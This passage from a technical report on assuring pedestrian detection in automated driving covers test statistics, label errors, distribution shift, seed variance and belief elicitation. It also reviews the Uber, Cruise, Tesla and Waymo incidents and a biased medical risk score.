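Separate encounters can also depend on one another. Suppose the team hires 300 people to cross in front of the car ten times each, and the detector finds them every time. If the detector's result for a given person is the same on all ten crossings, the 3,000 encounters count as only 300 independent ones. The upper limit on the miss rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1 per cent, instead of 0.1 per cent. The correct limit probably lies between these two values. A test without misses doesn't show how misses cluster, so the team has to learn that elsewhere, for example from the misses of an earlier version.

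Salako and Zhao explain that failures cluster in many systems because the inputs that cause them often lie close together, so a system that receives one such input tends to receive several in a row. Conditions can also worsen gradually, as when a drive continues into dusk. In their analysis, assuming that failures are independent is sometimes harmless but can also make the reliability claim too optimistic.

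Researchers who compare driving models face the same problem. *MOVER* (2026), a paper on route planning, counted 29 collisions for one model and 18 for another. A test that treated the collisions as independent gave a p-value of 0.14, too high to establish a difference. The evidence is even weaker than this, because successive observations share a scene and so aren't independent.

The team also can't easily avoid the larger test for 10^-5 by testing the camera and the radar separately. According to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), using two sensors shortens the test as much as if they were independent only when the correlation between their failures is about as small as each sensor's failure probability. In the paper's best case for two subsystems, the goal of better-than-human driving still requires 36.9 billion images.

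### Wrong labels

If an annotator overlooked a pedestrian, a test cannot count it as a miss when the function overlooks the same person. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used public collection of driving images. Those images had 896 pedestrian labels. Several annotators searched each image for people, and at least 11 others then answered simple questions about each figure, such as whether it was a real human. The recheck found 384 errors, of which 228 were people without a box and 156 were badly placed boxes. The share of missing or misplaced labels ranged from 18 to 49 per cent, depending on how small or doubtful a figure could be and still count.

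Even a much lower share of missing labels can make a failing detector appear to pass. Suppose the braking car's detector finds all 2,995 labelled pedestrians, but the annotators overlooked another 30, of whom the detector missed ten. The test records no misses, but the detector actually missed 10 of 3,025 pedestrians, or 0.33 per cent, which is more than three times the limit. Pedestrians whom annotators overlook also tend to be hard to see, so the detector is likely to miss them more often than others.

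Penquitt and colleagues estimate that even their careful labels left out about 0.5 per cent of pedestrians, five times the miss rate the braking team wants to rule out. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the first is a share of people in single images and the second is a share of encounters. An annotator who works through a whole video can notice a person in one image after overlooking them in another, which is a good reason to label encounters from whole videos.

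### A changed environment

The test result applies only to encounters like those in the test. Suppose the detector misses 5 per cent of people on electric scooters and almost nobody else. If scooters make up 0.5 per cent of encounters, the overall miss rate is 0.025 per cent, well within the limit. The test includes about 15 scooters, and the detector has a 46 per cent chance of finding them all. If scooters later become ten times as common, the miss rate rises to 0.25 per cent and exceeds the limit, although neither the network nor the test has changed. The data can also shift because the camera's sensor ages, as Abrecht and colleagues mention. They note that the standard for the safety of the intended functionality requires makers to keep monitoring the system in the field.

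Sometimes the test already differs from real use when the system is first deployed. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, examined NAVSIM, a common benchmark for models that plan a car's path. They found that 89.6 per cent of its test scenes lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model twice, once on the original data and once on data from areas separate from the test areas, and compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which were in neither version's training data.

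The three models that use cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when their training data did not include the test locations. A model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored only 1.5 points lower. For one model, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot and 0.7 points elsewhere. Some models drew stretches of road that no camera could see, presumably because they had memorised those stretches in training.

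The finding is disputed. Earlier researchers removed one city from the training data and found no drop for one of these models on scenes that a computer had partly redrawn. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other models, and both lost about 11 points in that city. A pedestrian detector has less use for a remembered road layout than a route planner does, so its loss may be smaller. The braking team should still test on streets absent from the training data. It should also calculate its uncertainty from whole drives, as Poh and colleagues did, because scenes from one drive resemble each other.

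The same change can affect some models more than others. When *Fail2Drive* (2026) obscured the stop signs in a simulator, three of four driving models were unaffected, but the share of signs the fourth ignored rose from 6 to 33 per cent.

### Equal scores, different networks

Those four models had different designs, but networks of one design can also differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training set but is not used in training. The held-out score then gives no reason to prefer one of these models, even if they behave differently on other data. The specification here includes everything that determines the trained model, such as the data and the loss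 function, as well as any written document.

In 2020 they trained the ResNet-50 classifier 50 times on the photographs of ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the random choices in training. They also adapted BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, 30 times with different seeds and starting values. They then stress-tested all the networks on corrupted versions of the ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

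| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the held-out photographs. A network's accuracy on the held-out photographs hardly predicted its accuracy on the corrupted images. Accuracy varied little on images with altered brightness, so underspecification affects some behaviours much more than others. Average accuracy also doesn't show all the differences between networks. Two ResNet-50 networks gave different answers for 24.5 per cent of the ImageNet photographs in the classes ImageNet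 shares with ObjectNet, and for 50.9 per cent of the ObjectNet images.

The 50 networks differed because the training data did not determine this behaviour, so it depended on the seed. If biased data were the whole explanation, they should all have failed in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in ten networks that look for diabetic eye disease, when they tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The evidence was weaker for ten networks that classify skin conditions. Accuracy varied more than chance would readily explain for only one skin type, and D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

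Recent work has found the same pattern in other properties. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, again changing only the seed. They then used a program to try to prove, for each of 100 images, that no slight change to the pixels could alter a network's answer. The standard deviation between networks was 0.057 percentage points for accuracy, but up to 28.9 points for the share of images with a proof. For ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the figures were 0.198 and up to 11.8 points. The similar accuracies are partly by design, because Le and Cao stopped training each network at a set accuracy, and the program had a limit of five minutes per image, but the spread in proofs is still too large to ignore.

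*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) studied speech recognition and found that the seed with the lowest error rate on familiar data had the highest on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations of medical imaging to show that when results vary between seeds, more evidence is needed to call one model better than another. None of these experiments used a pedestrian detector, but the braking team trains its detector in the same general way.

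The team should test the network that it will install, and test again after retraining, even if the data have not changed. It should not train many networks and keep whichever passes. If ten networks with a miss rate of exactly 10^-3 are each tested on a fresh set of 2,995 encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Le and Cao note that a seed that looks good on one set of images may not look good on the next. In their experiment, results on two halves of the test images agreed closely for the digit images but only weakly for the Mars images.

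### When annotators disagree

Some figures have no agreed label to check the detector against. *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a benchmark of unusual obstacles on the road, asked three annotators which responses by the car would be acceptable in each scene, such as keeping its speed and lane. They disagreed on 380 of the 1,768 scenes (21.49 per cent), which then needed adjudication, and on 20.69 per cent of the scenes in which the obstacle was a living being. One extra response from one annotator counted as a disagreement, so many of the differences may be minor. But somebody who receives only the final labels cannot tell which ones the annotators had disputed.

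Some disagreements between annotators are simple mistakes. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), four of five annotators labelled one road user as a pedestrian and another as a bicycle, and the fifth swapped the labels. Other disagreements come from the image or the labelling rule. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) discusses the common rule that a cyclist with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian, which is of little use when a parked car hides the cyclist's feet.

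They measure the ambiguity of a figure from the answers to the question of whether it is a human being. With n answers in all, of which n_yes are "yes" and n_? are "can't tell", the ambiguity is

α = 1 − (1 − n_?/n) · 2 · |n_yes/(n − n_?) − 1/2|,

and it is 1 if nobody can tell. Suppose that of 11 annotators, six answer "yes", three "no" and two "can't tell". Then α = 1 − (9/11) · 2 · (6/9 − 1/2) ≈ 0.73. With nine "yes", one "no" and one "can't tell", it falls to about 0.27.

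Schwirten and colleagues used a trained model, instead of asking annotators again, to estimate how ambiguous the figures in a pedestrian detector's test set were. When they removed the highly ambiguous figures, every measure of the detector's performance improved, as expected. Assessors should be wary of such improvements, because the ambiguous figures were often people partly hidden by something, and a person half hidden by a parked van may be about to step out.

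In an illustrative test of 10,000 encounters, annotators agree that 9,900 involve a pedestrian but disagree about whether the figure in each of the other 100 is one. The detector misses five of the agreed pedestrians and ignores 40 of the disputed figures. Its miss rate is 0.05 per cent (5/9,900) if the disputed figures are excluded and 0.45 per cent (45/10,000) if they all count as pedestrians. The limit of 0.1 per cent lies between the two, so the test does not show whether the detector meets it. A larger test of the same kind would not help, since it would contain more disputed figures. The team has to find out what the figures are, for example from later images, or report both rates.

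### Four kinds of evidence

Since a measured rate depends on so many assumptions, a safety argument needs other evidence too. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) starts from how a failure occurs. A cause such as unsuitable training data leaves the model with a weakness. Certain inputs trigger the weakness and produce an error, which becomes a failure if the rest of the system does not catch it. Four kinds of evidence address different parts of this chain.

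| Kind of evidence | Example for the braking car | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured failure rate | 2,995 encounters without a miss | An upper limit for encounters like those in the test | Rare groups, changed conditions, missing requirements |
| Evaluation of the model's weaknesses | Misses sorted by light, distance and posture; length of runs of misses | Where and how the detector fails | Weaknesses nobody looked for |
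| Operation-time measures | A plausibility check, a comparison with radar, a lower speed in rain | What share of the errors the system catches | Errors that the detector and the check have in common |
| Design-time measures | More balanced training data, a narrower operational design domain | That the team has dealt with a known cause | Whether failures have become rarer |

Of the four kinds of evidence, only the measured rate directly estimates how often the detector fails, but Burton expects that it will not usually be enough by itself, because it only approximates the rate on the road. The second kind of evidence makes the estimate more credible. If the team knows that the detector mainly misses people in dark clothing after dusk, it can check whether the test included enough such people.

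Burton measures the third kind by its diagnostic coverage, the share of a class of errors that it catches. If the detector misses 0.2 per cent of pedestrians and a comparison with radar catches 60 per cent of those misses, 0.08 per cent remain, which is within the limit. But the team needs a sample of misses to estimate the 60 per cent, and 3,000 encounters will produce only about six. It could stage difficult scenes to produce more, if it can show that the radar comparison catches as large a share of the misses in ordinary traffic. Burton also warns that, although a plausibility check can remove many false reports, some missed detections may have no effective remedy during operation.

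The fourth kind of evidence is the least direct. Doubling the number of umbrella images is sensible, but only new measurements can show that it helped. Burton's framework shows where each piece of evidence belongs and what it has to support, but it does not calculate how much confidence the four kinds give together. He calls the final step, from the evidence to the claim that the system is acceptably safe, a "leap of faith" that the team should make as small as possible.

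### Sorting a surprising output

When the detector gives an unexpected output, the team has to find out what to repair. There is little published guidance on how to do this. University of York's *3.1.6 Identifying machine learning deviations* asks developers to identify why a learned component might depart from its required behaviour, but its practical guidance still reads "To be determined". The following procedure combines the distinctions made so far. The team checks the model last, because retraining a network to match a wrong label or a mistaken requirement makes the car worse.

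1. **Reproduce the output.** Save the images, the scores and the version of the network, and run it again. If the output changes, look for a hardware or software fault first.
2. **Find out what was there.** Use earlier and later images and any other sensor. If nobody can tell, add the encounter to the disputed ones. If the output was right and the label agrees, the engineers' expectation was wrong and the detector needs no repair.
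3. **Check the label against the written rule.** Ask several annotators who have seen neither the output nor the old label. If they agree with one another but not with the label, it is a *wrong label*. Correct it and look for the same mistake in the training data.
4. **Check whether the rule settles the case.** If it is silent, has two readings or does not say what its writers meant, there is a *missing requirement*. The people responsible decide what they want, and the team changes the rule and the labels it affects.
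5. **Check the rule against the hazard.** If it says exactly what the team wanted but following it could injure someone, it is a *wrong intention*. For example, the team may have wanted the detector to ignore people behind roadside railings, and then learn that children climb through them. The team then has to revise the hazard analysis as well as the rule.
6. **Examine the model.** If the label, the rule and the intention are all sound and the output is still wrong, it is a *wrong model*. The cause may be a gap in the training data, sensitivity to small changes in the image, or reliance on something irrelevant in the background.

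The second step can be difficult on the road. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. The team has to work out what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on its model of how people move. Salako and Muhammad also show that failure records that don't distinguish misses from false reports can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

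In the third step, the team should check whose labelling rules the test images follow, especially if it has borrowed the images. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) notes that data sets name, split and merge classes differently, so a detector can give a sensible answer and still score lower. Checking labels by asking only a few people one quick question is also risky. In the KITTI study, the cheapest check, which asked only whether the figure was a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors.

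One output can have more than one fault. For example, the annotators may have overlooked the person under the umbrella in both the training and the test images, and the team then has to correct the labels before retraining. The team should therefore go through the remaining steps even after it finds a fault.

A team that rechecks only the outputs its test counted as errors will make the detector look better than it is. Suppose a test of 10,000 encounters shows 12 misses, and a recheck finds that seven of these "pedestrians" were posters. That leaves five misses, or 0.05 per cent. But the annotators and the detector both missed another eight people, and nobody rechecks those images because the label and the output agree. The detector therefore missed 13 people, or 0.13 per cent, which is above the limit. To find the other eight, the team has to recheck images where the label and the output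 agree, starting with those where the radar or a differently trained detector detects a person.

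## Checking what people believe the function does, and what accidents show

The braking team learns from testing what the detector does, but drivers, assessors and pedestrians act on their beliefs about it. Those beliefs can be wrong even if the test was sound, and a driver who trusts the car too much may not catch a failure in time.

### Whose beliefs matter, and what forms them

Each group bases different decisions on its beliefs. Engineers choose which scenes to test and where to add a safeguard, and assessors decide whether the car may go on sale. Drivers decide how closely to watch the road, and pedestrians decide whether to step in front of an approaching car. Drivers need to know whether the car will brake for someone in a dark coat at night, but they don't need to know what a loss function is.

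Engineers and assessors rely heavily on metrics, which they can misread. An assessor who sees that a detector finds 99 per cent of pedestrians may assume that the testers counted encounters, when they counted images. Drivers have the manual but may not read it. A warning that the system may not detect every pedestrian in all conditions is true of every detector, so it doesn't help a driver predict what this one will do.

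Drivers also learn from experience, but they learn little about rare failures this way. In the illustrative figures for the braking car, a driver fails to brake for a pedestrian about once in 100 hours, so someone who drives 300 hours a year needs the system about three times. Suppose the system missed one pedestrian in ten, a hundred times the limit for the camera. It would have a 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, chance of working all three times, so after a year most drivers of this dangerous car would never have seen it fail.

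People form some beliefs about a system before they have driven the car. *What's in a Name?* (Teoh, 2020), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five systems that steer and control speed but need a driver to supervise them. The drivers were given only the product names, without the makers' names or any description. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Tesla's "Autopilot", compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 per cent for the others.

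Of the five systems, only Cadillac's "Super Cruise" was designed for hands-free driving, so people both overestimated and underestimated what the systems were designed to do. The survey cannot separate the effect of the word "Autopilot" from the publicity around it. It also measured what people said they believed, not how they drove.

### Explanations that do not depend on the model

Engineers often try to understand a network with a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that an output is thought to depend on. If the map highlights a pedestrian's legs, they may conclude that the network recognises people by their legs. That conclusion is justified only if the map depends on what the network has learned.

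Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took trained image classifiers, including a large one for photographs and smaller ones for clothing and handwritten digits, and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change too. They also compared maps from networks trained on randomly shuffled labels with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

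Some methods passed, including a simple one that measures how strongly the output responds to each pixel. But the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the layers nearest the output were random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network. People find an outline of a pedestrian convincing as an explanation because they would look at the pedestrian too.

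The braking team can run the same test before using such a map in a safety argument. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, and engineers can still draw the wrong conclusion from the map. If they believe the detector relies on legs, they should hide the legs in a set of images and count how many people it still detects.

### Comparing predictions with logged behaviour

To find out whether people trust the car in the right situations, the team can ask them to predict what it will do in particular scenes and compare their answers with the logs. A questionnaire about trust does not show whether their trust is well placed. The following procedure works for engineers, assessors and drivers.

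1. Write down which decision each group makes, and choose scenes that bear on it. For drivers, these might be people crossing at night, between parked cars or away from a crossing.
2. Run the current version of the software on all the scenes and store the results where the participants cannot see them. If the recordings come from an older car, feed them through the current version first.
3. Show each participant what they would know at the time. Stop the video before the car would respond, and ask a concrete question: "Will the car brake by itself for this person?" Allow "don't know", and ask how sure they are.
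4. Ask separately what the car should do. Otherwise some people will report their wishes as predictions.
5. Compare the answers with the logs scene by scene. Count the cases where someone expected braking that did not come separately from those where the car braked unexpectedly.
6. Ask people who were sure and wrong why they expected that answer. If several of them mention the same sentence in the manual, change the sentence and test it on new people.
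7. Repeat the comparison with new scenes after each software update that could change the answers.

If the car misses one pedestrian in 1,000, a person who expects it to brake every time will be right in 99.9 per cent of ordinary encounters without knowing anything about its weaknesses. The team therefore needs many scenes in which the car fails, and will have to stage most of them with dummies on a test track.

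The table shows the average answers in an illustrative study with 40 scenes. The car braked in 20 and failed to brake in the other 20. Everyone answered yes or no.

| Group | Expected braking, and the car braked | Expected braking, but the car did not brake | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 31 of 40 |
| Assessors | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 27 of 40 |
| Drivers | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 40 |

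Assessors and drivers predict the car's behaviour equally well when it works. In 16 of the 20 scenes where the car gives no help, the drivers expect it to, which is when their own attention matters most. The team deliberately picked difficult scenes, so this proportion is not a general rate of overtrust.

The answers also don't show what a driver does after an uneventful hour behind the wheel. To find that out, the team has to record where drivers look and how quickly they take over. Uber had such recordings when one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian.

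### Tempe, March 2018

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates serious transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs a crash in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. An automated test vehicle, a Volvo converted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

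Uber clearly intended the vehicle to cope with people who cross between junctions, or at least knew that it would meet them. Its training prepared operators for jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told the investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing there. But the software had no provision for them. It used an object's previous positions and a typical goal for its class to predict where the object would go. It assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of driving along that lane, for example, but assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It also assigned no goal to an object of the class "other", which it treated as standing still.

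The software was also designed to discard an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's class, which made this worse. The table shows the consequences for the woman in Tempe.

| Seconds before impact | Speed of the vehicle | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
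| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and other in turn | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Into the vehicle's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked her until impact. But each time the software changed her classification, it treated her as a new object with no previous positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It could have done so without identifying her as a pedestrian. A requirement to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes would have preserved the evidence of her movement, and Uber made this change after the crash.

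The common belief that the car could not recognise jaywalkers is only partly right. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the missing crosswalk. In another, it explains that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, and might predict that they would cross if it classified them as pedestrians continuously. The second account fits the design better. The software did not assume that pedestrians would cross there, and it discarded the measurements that could have made up for this.

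Uber chose the braking rules deliberately. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or an equally abrupt change in braking, the software delayed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to act, but did not alert her. If a collision was still unavoidable afterwards, it sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle gradually. The design did not allow maximum braking solely to make the impact less severe. Uber said it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, which is the braking car's second hazard. In Tempe, the one-second delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact and the alert came 0.2 seconds before it, and the vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph.

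The Volvo's own emergency braking system could have provided an independent check, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

The operator evidently expected the vehicle to manage without her. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, she was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads. The NTSB calls this a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber's managers relied on operators to watch the road, but they had removed the second operator from the vehicles and rarely used the recordings that would have shown whether the remaining one was paying attention.

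The pedestrian may also have held a mistaken belief. The investigators could not determine whether she failed to see the vehicle, misjudged its speed or assumed it would brake for her. They found drugs in her blood that can impair judgement.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The gap in the software is part of the inadequate risk assessment, so it explains only some of what went wrong.

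### San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car struck her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the pedestrian landed in the car's lane about 0.78 seconds before the car reached her, and a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The car braked from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before the impact. The car's specification is more relevant to what it did after the impact.

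Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes how the car is intended to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision. In many cases it pulls over out of traffic, and in others it stays where it is, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

Just before the impact, the laser scanners that track objects for the collision software had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view. The software therefore located her incorrectly and classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car. The rule for such an impact was to move to the outermost lane and stop there instead of making an emergency stop.

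The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software looked for another place to stop. The car first stopped about 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again at about 1.83 seconds. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres). No part of the system had recognised that a person was underneath. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

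Unlike in Tempe, the changing classification of the pedestrian did not affect this part of the accident. When choosing what to do after a collision, the software treated everything that was not a vehicle or a large object as a pedestrian. This cautious rule worked as designed, but the choice of manoeuvre also depended on the pedestrian's location, which the software got wrong.

The rule was flawed as well as the car's perception. The car would have stayed still if it had located the impact correctly, but the rule allowed it to drive on after hitting someone, based on a position that it could easily get wrong. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. As a negative specification, this could read: "After contact with anything that may be a person, the car must never move until somebody has established where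 that person is." The car would then sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump, which is the disruption that pulling over was meant to prevent.

Cruise's understanding of what the car had done changed overnight. At 12:16 a.m., its communications staff, who did not yet know otherwise, drafted a statement for reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues in a company chat channel about the second movement, and by the morning the company's leaders knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

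Cruise's staff then met regulators. According to Quinn Emanuel, they played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and fully. Journalists saw only a version that ended before the car hit the pedestrian. Outsiders were misinformed because Cruise's staff did not share what they knew, and better documentation of the software would not have changed that.

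Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead the regulators. That finding deserves some caution because the lawyers' clients were Cruise and General Motors, and they interviewed employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), a commentator at Stanford, points out that their report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent's technical account is more detailed, but it depends on Cruise's data and documents, and the public version omits many passages to protect business information.

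### Mountain View, March 2018

Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, while its Autopilot system was steering. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) dates the crash to 9:27 a.m. on 23 March 2018. The car was approaching a gore area, the paved wedge between a motorway and an exit ramp. It moved left into the wedge and hit the crash barrier at about 70 mph, killing the driver, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020).

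Autopilot was supposed to keep the car in its lane. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, a trade-press account of the NTSB's findings, describes how the system lost track of the lane lines and began to follow other lines to the left. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, when the car was nearly centred in a painted wedge where nobody should drive, the system again detected a line on the right with high confidence. It was keeping the car between the two lines that marked the wedge, as it would in a lane. The collision warning did not sound, the emergency brakes did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

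The driver knew about the problem. According to Insurance Journal's report on the NTSB's evidence, he had complained that Autopilot steered towards this area on earlier trips, and data from the car showed that he had corrected it. He would probably have predicted the failure correctly in the elicitation procedure. Yet the car did not detect his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash. In its statement of the probable cause, the NTSB names the system's limitations, the driver's distraction (probably by a game on his phone) and his overreliance on Autopilot. People can know that a system fails at a particular place and still stop watching it, so the braking team should record drivers' attention as well as their predictions.

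"System limitations" is a broad term, and does not show whether Tesla's requirements left out gore areas or the system failed to meet them.

### Robotaxi recalls in 2026

A recall notice can reveal a gap before anyone is hurt. In May 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could drive into floodwater. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that on 20 April, an empty vehicle reached an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but did not stop.

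IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* summarises the regulator's letter, which states that the software could recognise the hazard and slow the vehicle, but still let it drive into standing water on faster roads. The fault was therefore in how the software responded to water, and better detection would not have fixed it. The correct response is also difficult to specify, because a car should drive through a shallow puddle but stop before a deep one, and its sensors may register much the same surface in both cases.

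While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it restricted operations in bad weather and changed its maps. In effect, it narrowed the operational design domain, because that was faster than specifying and testing a new behaviour.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* counts at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Some of the vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Here the failure may have come earlier, since ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that the software could not recognise the construction zones and ramp closures. Waymo again narrowed the domain, this time by keeping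 its vehicles off freeways.

Another recall for closed freeway lanes followed in November. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) attributes it to 11 entries into closed lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* seems to describe the same filing but gives a count of 3,871 vehicles, the same as in June. Both are secondary accounts, so the official filing is a better source for the number.

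The Machine Record also mentions a recall involving intersections where a person directs traffic, a situation much like the IET's example of the police officer at a red light. A gap that is well known in the literature can evidently still appear in a working product.

None of these accounts quotes the requirements Waymo's engineers worked from. The specification may have omitted flooded roads, closed ramps and hand signals, or it may have covered them and the software failed to meet it. An omission is more plausible for the flood, because the vehicle recognised the hazard and then responded inadequately.

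### A medical score that measured the wrong thing

A specification can also fail without any accident. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that helped US hospitals choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the developers had trained the software to predict future costs, which are easier to obtain from records.

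The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The software closely matched its specification, but the hospitals had intended something different. A test against recorded costs would have confirmed that the software worked as specified. Doctors who took the score as a measure of need were mistaken, and predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected their belief. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a separate measure of how ill the patients were.

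### What case reports cannot show

Accident reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they do not show how common such failures are. Uber's vehicles had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often they met someone crossing between junctions, but the operators said only that this happened "occasionally". The NTSB also lists 37 other crashes and incidents with Uber's test vehicles between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. Needless braking may have caused some of these, but the count does not show how many.

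The size of a recall also does not show how often a function fails. Waymo's flood recall notice lists 100 per cent of the vehicles as having the defect because they all ran the same software, but not all of them drove into water.

Even when the distance driven is known, one accident gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Quinn Emanuel describes the San Francisco accident as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. If such injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for one injury in five million miles runs from one in about 0.9 million miles to one in nearly 200 million. That range assumes that somebody chose the five million miles in advance, but people did the calculation because the accident had just happened, which makes the rate look higher than it is.

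A case report also cannot establish that a better specification would have prevented the accident. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have correctly identified the pedestrian in Tempe and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Volvo simulated its own braking system in 20 variations of the accident and found that the car would have avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

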